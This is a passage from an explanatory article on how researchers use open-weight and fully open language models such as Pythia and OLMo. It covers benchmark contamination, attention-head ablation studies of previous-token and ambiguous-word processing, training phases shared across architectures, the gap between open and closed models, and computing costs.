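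The researchers then tested whether such matches raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half they had held back. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in four rewritten versions of each question per 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored about 10 or 11 percentage points higher on the held-back half than the same models trained without the rewrites. But rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score.

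None of these were psychology tasks, but the MuSR result weakens a common defence against contamination. Trott and his colleagues wrote new stories for GPT-3, which rules out word-for-word memorisation. But the stories followed the standard pattern of the false-belief task, and the MuSR experiments suggest that practice on similar items can raise scores on new ones. By 2026 the stories were no longer new, because the team had published an example in the paper and put its data online. Pythia could not have trained on them, because its training data, the Pile, dates from 2020. Researchers can search the training data of OLMo 2, the best performer, but outsiders can't do this for the Llama and Qwen models in the same study.

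Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the contamination only because its makers had published the data. They searched so little of the first-stage data that finding no match would not have ruled one out.

Public data can also become harder to get. The Pile includes Books3, a large collection of pirated books, and in 2023 the Pile's main host took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Copies still circulate, but it is doubtful whether researchers can legally download the complete Pile, and this may depend on the country. A version without the disputed parts is safer to use, but researchers can't use it to check whether a test appeared in the missing parts. Pythia's weights remain easy to get, so this mostly affects studies that need to search its training text, for which Olmo is now the more practical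 choice.

### What each kind of research needs

Michaelov and colleagues describe how their three problems affect six research goals. In the table, "in principle" means a closed model would be enough only if its maker or the researcher could deal with the problems listed.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
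| Producing solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | In principle, if its version is stable | Yes |
| Comparing models | In principle, if versions are stable and the language model's part in the result is clear | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | In principle, if both those conditions hold and the necessary information is available | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

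The third and fourth rows are more favorable to closed models than the paper's own argument is. They don't list information restriction as an obstacle, although the paper says that text alone is generally not enough for measuring or comparing models. The rows are right for a study that only counts correct answers, but not for one that compares "leaves" with "water". The "yes" for open-weight models in those rows also needs qualifying because, as the paper notes elsewhere, an unknown overlap between the training data and the test can seriously distort a result. A psychologist who gives a classic false-belief story to a Llama model can measure its answer exactly and still not know whether the story was in its training data.

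## What public weights and checkpoints make possible, and how far the findings carry

Researchers who have a model's weights can record what its attention heads do and switch some of them off. If they also have its checkpoints, they can find out when in training a head began to behave as it does. Trott has used Pythia for both kinds of research.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

A transformer model passes text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Some heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one, which Trott calls 1-back attention. In his September 2025 paper on generalizability, he tested whether it develops the same way in different models. He expected to find it even in very small ones, because the previous word is so useful for predicting the next.

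He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. He gave all 36 models sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, and scored every head on every sentence:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. The sum begins with the second token because the first has nothing before it. Suppose that in "She liked the lamb" a head directs 0.8 of the attention from "liked" to "She", 0.6 of the attention from "the" to "liked", and 0.7 of the attention from "lamb" to "the". Its score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.7.

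In models of all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model over training and compared their curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, 1-back attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

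The shared timing is more informative than the correlations, which are less impressive than they look. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

The locations of the heads were much less consistent. Pythia-14M, the smallest model, has six layers of four heads each. Its strongest 1-back heads tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, even though every seed was trained on the same collection of text. Locations varied even more between models of different sizes.

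Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions, which would have required disabling them and measuring what changed. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he calls the study a "purely behavioral assessment" of the heads.

### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, disabled attention heads in their study of ambiguous words. They used existing human ratings of how closely related a word's meanings were in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). They kept only the 504 pairs with ambiguous nouns, because the word that clarifies the meaning comes before the noun in those pairs and Pythia can use only earlier words.

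The model represents "lamb" with a different list of numbers in each sentence. The researchers measured the distance between the two lists and tested how well these distances predicted the human ratings. The distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings in Pythia-14M, 52.4% in the 410-million-parameter model, and 59.8% in the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The human level, based on how well the raters agreed with each other, was 64%. Increasing size helped less and less, since the 410-million-parameter model achieved 92% of the largest Pythia model's score with about 3% of its parameters.

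Performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M began to direct more attention from the ambiguous noun to its clue, which made them candidates for the mechanism. But the clue always came directly before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous token would have done the same.

Rivière and Trott therefore ran three stress tests. First, they subtracted each head's general tendency to attend to the previous token. Both heads had favoured the clue beyond this baseline during training, but only one still did at the end. Second, they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". The head that still favoured the clue moved its attention to "of", while the other stayed on "friendly". Third, they put the clue in a verb ("He swung the bat") or an earlier noun ("The pond was drained"), and mostly different heads responded. Pythia-14M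 therefore seems to have no general mechanism for ambiguous words. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that kept attending to the clue whatever its position or part of speech.

The researchers disabled a head by overwriting the weights that determine where it directs attention, either with zeros or with their values from the first step of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, zeroing the candidate heads reduced the variance explained more than zeroing the comparison heads did. The difference was about a fifth of the original variance explained, or about a third when they used the early weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference was tiny on average and disappeared in the layer that best matched the human ratings.

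Disabling the heads that behaved most like a general mechanism had little effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads do the same work, since the larger model has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has only 24. That is plausible, but the disabled heads may instead attend to the clue without contributing much. Either way, a high attention score does not show that the model depends on a head, which is a reason for caution about the 1-back study.

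Rivière and Trott also left open whether the candidate heads are specific to ambiguity. The heads may do the same for "marinated pork", which has only one meaning. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott cautions against calling them "disambiguation heads".

The checkpoints show that in Pythia-14M, disabling one of the two heads did more damage early in training, while disabling the other did more damage later. Rivière and Trott call this shift "passing the baton", and it would not be visible in the finished model alone. They also repeated the timing analysis on nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The changes came at similar training steps each time, but the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

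### Pythia is small and old

Pythia dates from 2023, and most of these results come from its smaller versions, so it is reasonable to ask whether they hold for the models people use in late 2026. Trott raised a similar objection in 2023, writing that findings about GPT-3 might be obsolete as soon as GPT-4 came out. He thought the objection was valid but still considered the research worthwhile. He returned to the subject in March 2025 in a newsletter post, *LLM-ology and the "moving target" problem*.

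Closed models have the same weakness. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, points out that the models in a paper will probably be obsolete by the time anyone reads it, so he sees little value in knowing which one scored higher. If all the models in a study share a behaviour or a fault, though, it may be general. By this standard, an old model can still be useful if researchers can compare it with others.

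A model's age also matters less for Trott's distributional baseline, since a success by Pythia counts regardless of how later models perform. Age is a stronger objection to claims about how language models work in general.

To make such claims, researchers first have to define what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 3 to do the same job after retraining. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways that mechanisms in different models might match.

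| Axis | Two mechanisms match if they... | Evidence from the two Pythia studies |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Disabling candidate heads clearly hurt the 14M model but barely affected the 410M model; not tested for 1-back heads |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Strong, with changes around steps 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Positional | are in similar layers | Limited, even between seeds of the same size |
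| Relational | connect to other components in similar ways | Not tested |
| Configurational | have weights with a similar geometric arrangement | Not tested |

Trott considers function the only axis that is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but his own experiments provide much better evidence about timing than about function. Induction heads, which other researchers discovered, give him a stronger example. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the token that came next will come next again. If "Sean Trott" appears early in a text, for instance, they make "Trott" more likely after the next "Sean". Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and these heads work with others that attend to the previous token. This evidence covers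 every axis except the configurational one.

The five axes let researchers compare models but do not predict which findings will hold in an unexamined model. Trott hopes a future classification of models will. He admits that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. Most also lack public seeds and checkpoints. He replies that generalizability is still important, even though these limits make it hard to study. That is true, but it is no reason to believe that a particular Pythia result applies to GPT-6.

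Researchers could avoid the problem by examining each important model directly, perhaps with automated tools. Trott argues that they would still need a theory of how the models resemble each other and differ. Outsiders also can't use such tools on a closed model, so unless its maker publishes the results, they have to extrapolate from models they can inspect.

### Training phases that different models share

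The best evidence that such extrapolation can work comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from several groups of models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and versions of GPT-2 that another project had trained on different text.

They also trained 18 small models, with six seeds for each of three designs. One design was Pythia's, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. Models with the same seed received the same text in the same order.

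Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared each model's predictions with word counts. Early in training, the predictions mostly followed how common each word is. They then most closely matched counts of two-word sequences, then of three-, four- and five-word sequences. This order held across designs, training texts and sizes. From training step 80 onward, the predictions of the three designs in the new experiment correlated at 0.93 or higher. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the next word may itself cause these phases.

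The timing was less consistent across model families. Larger Pythia models usually entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. Trott tested only Pythia, so his finding that 1-back attention starts earlier in larger models may not hold for other families.

The shared pattern is also clearest early in training, when models can do least. At that stage, three simple measures (how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context) together explained up to 98% of the variance in a model's predictions. The figure later fell most for the largest Pythia models, though never below half. These models began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests during this later phase, so the abilities that interest most users may depend on whatever the simple measures leave out. The Mamba and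 RWKV models were also tiny, with at most 169 million parameters, and had been trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

Trott has found that larger models are more alike than smaller ones. In one analysis, he measured when Pythia models assign a higher probability to "I gave him the ball" than to "I gave the ball to him". Models of the same size trained from different random seeds became similar after 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, then drifted apart somewhat. The larger models later became more alike again. When he grouped the models by how similar their predictions were, the 14-million-parameter models were somewhat apart from the rest. This is a problem for the study of ambiguous words, because its clearest evidence about what the attention heads do comes from Pythia-14M, the size least like the others.

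These studies cover only how models learn to predict text, not the further training that companies use to make current products follow instructions and reason at length. A Pythia result is therefore a better guide to the early training of a new model than to the behaviour of the finished product.

### How far open models are behind

Another objection is that open models are not good enough. For open-weight models, this objection is much weaker than it was in 2023. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. On its own capability index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

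The gap between open and closed models may depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Contamination of the public tests may make open models look closer than they are.

These estimates are for models with public weights, but Trott asks for more than that. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists the Kimi family among models that offer downloadable weights, not among those that also provide training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

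Fully open models are at least as far behind closed models as the best open-weight model is, because they are open-weight models too, and they may be much further behind. In Trott's 2026 false-belief study, the best fully open model, OLMo 2, only matched the score of a 2022 version of GPT-3, though this is a single test and there are newer OLMo models.

How much this matters depends on the research question. A psychologist who wants exact word probabilities from a strong recent model can use Kimi. If she wants to know what text the model was trained on before it learned to interpret "marinated lamb", she needs public training data and checkpoints, and will usually have to accept a weaker model. Neither Pythia study required a strong model.

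### Computing and skill

Some of this research needs little computing power. Trott ran his 36 models on a 2022 Mac laptop. Rivière and Trott used a laptop and an Nvidia server that another researcher made available. Even so, they examined all 154 checkpoints only for Pythia-14M, and 20 for each of the larger models.

Costs also limit which models exist to study. The extra Pythia seeds stop at 410 million parameters, so researchers can check whether a result depends on chance much more easily in small models than in large ones. A lab with little money will tend to choose the smallest models, whose results seem least likely to carry over to other models.

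Overwriting an attention head's weights, unlike typing a question into a chatbot, takes programming skill and a good understanding of the model's design. Trott and Rivière have put their code online, which makes it easier for others to repeat or adapt their experiments. Renting a hosted model helps less, because hosting services usually return only text and perhaps some probabilities. To change the weights, researchers generally need control of the machine running the model, whether they own or rent it.

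Shared public computing could cover part of the cost. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Spirling proposed something similar, a CERN for open models. Such a project pays for the training once, but researchers elsewhere still need machines to run their experiments. A single model also wouldn't solve Trott's sampling problem. He wants more open models trained under controlled conditions, so that researchers can change one feature at a time, and expects that building them will take large-scale coordination between institutions.
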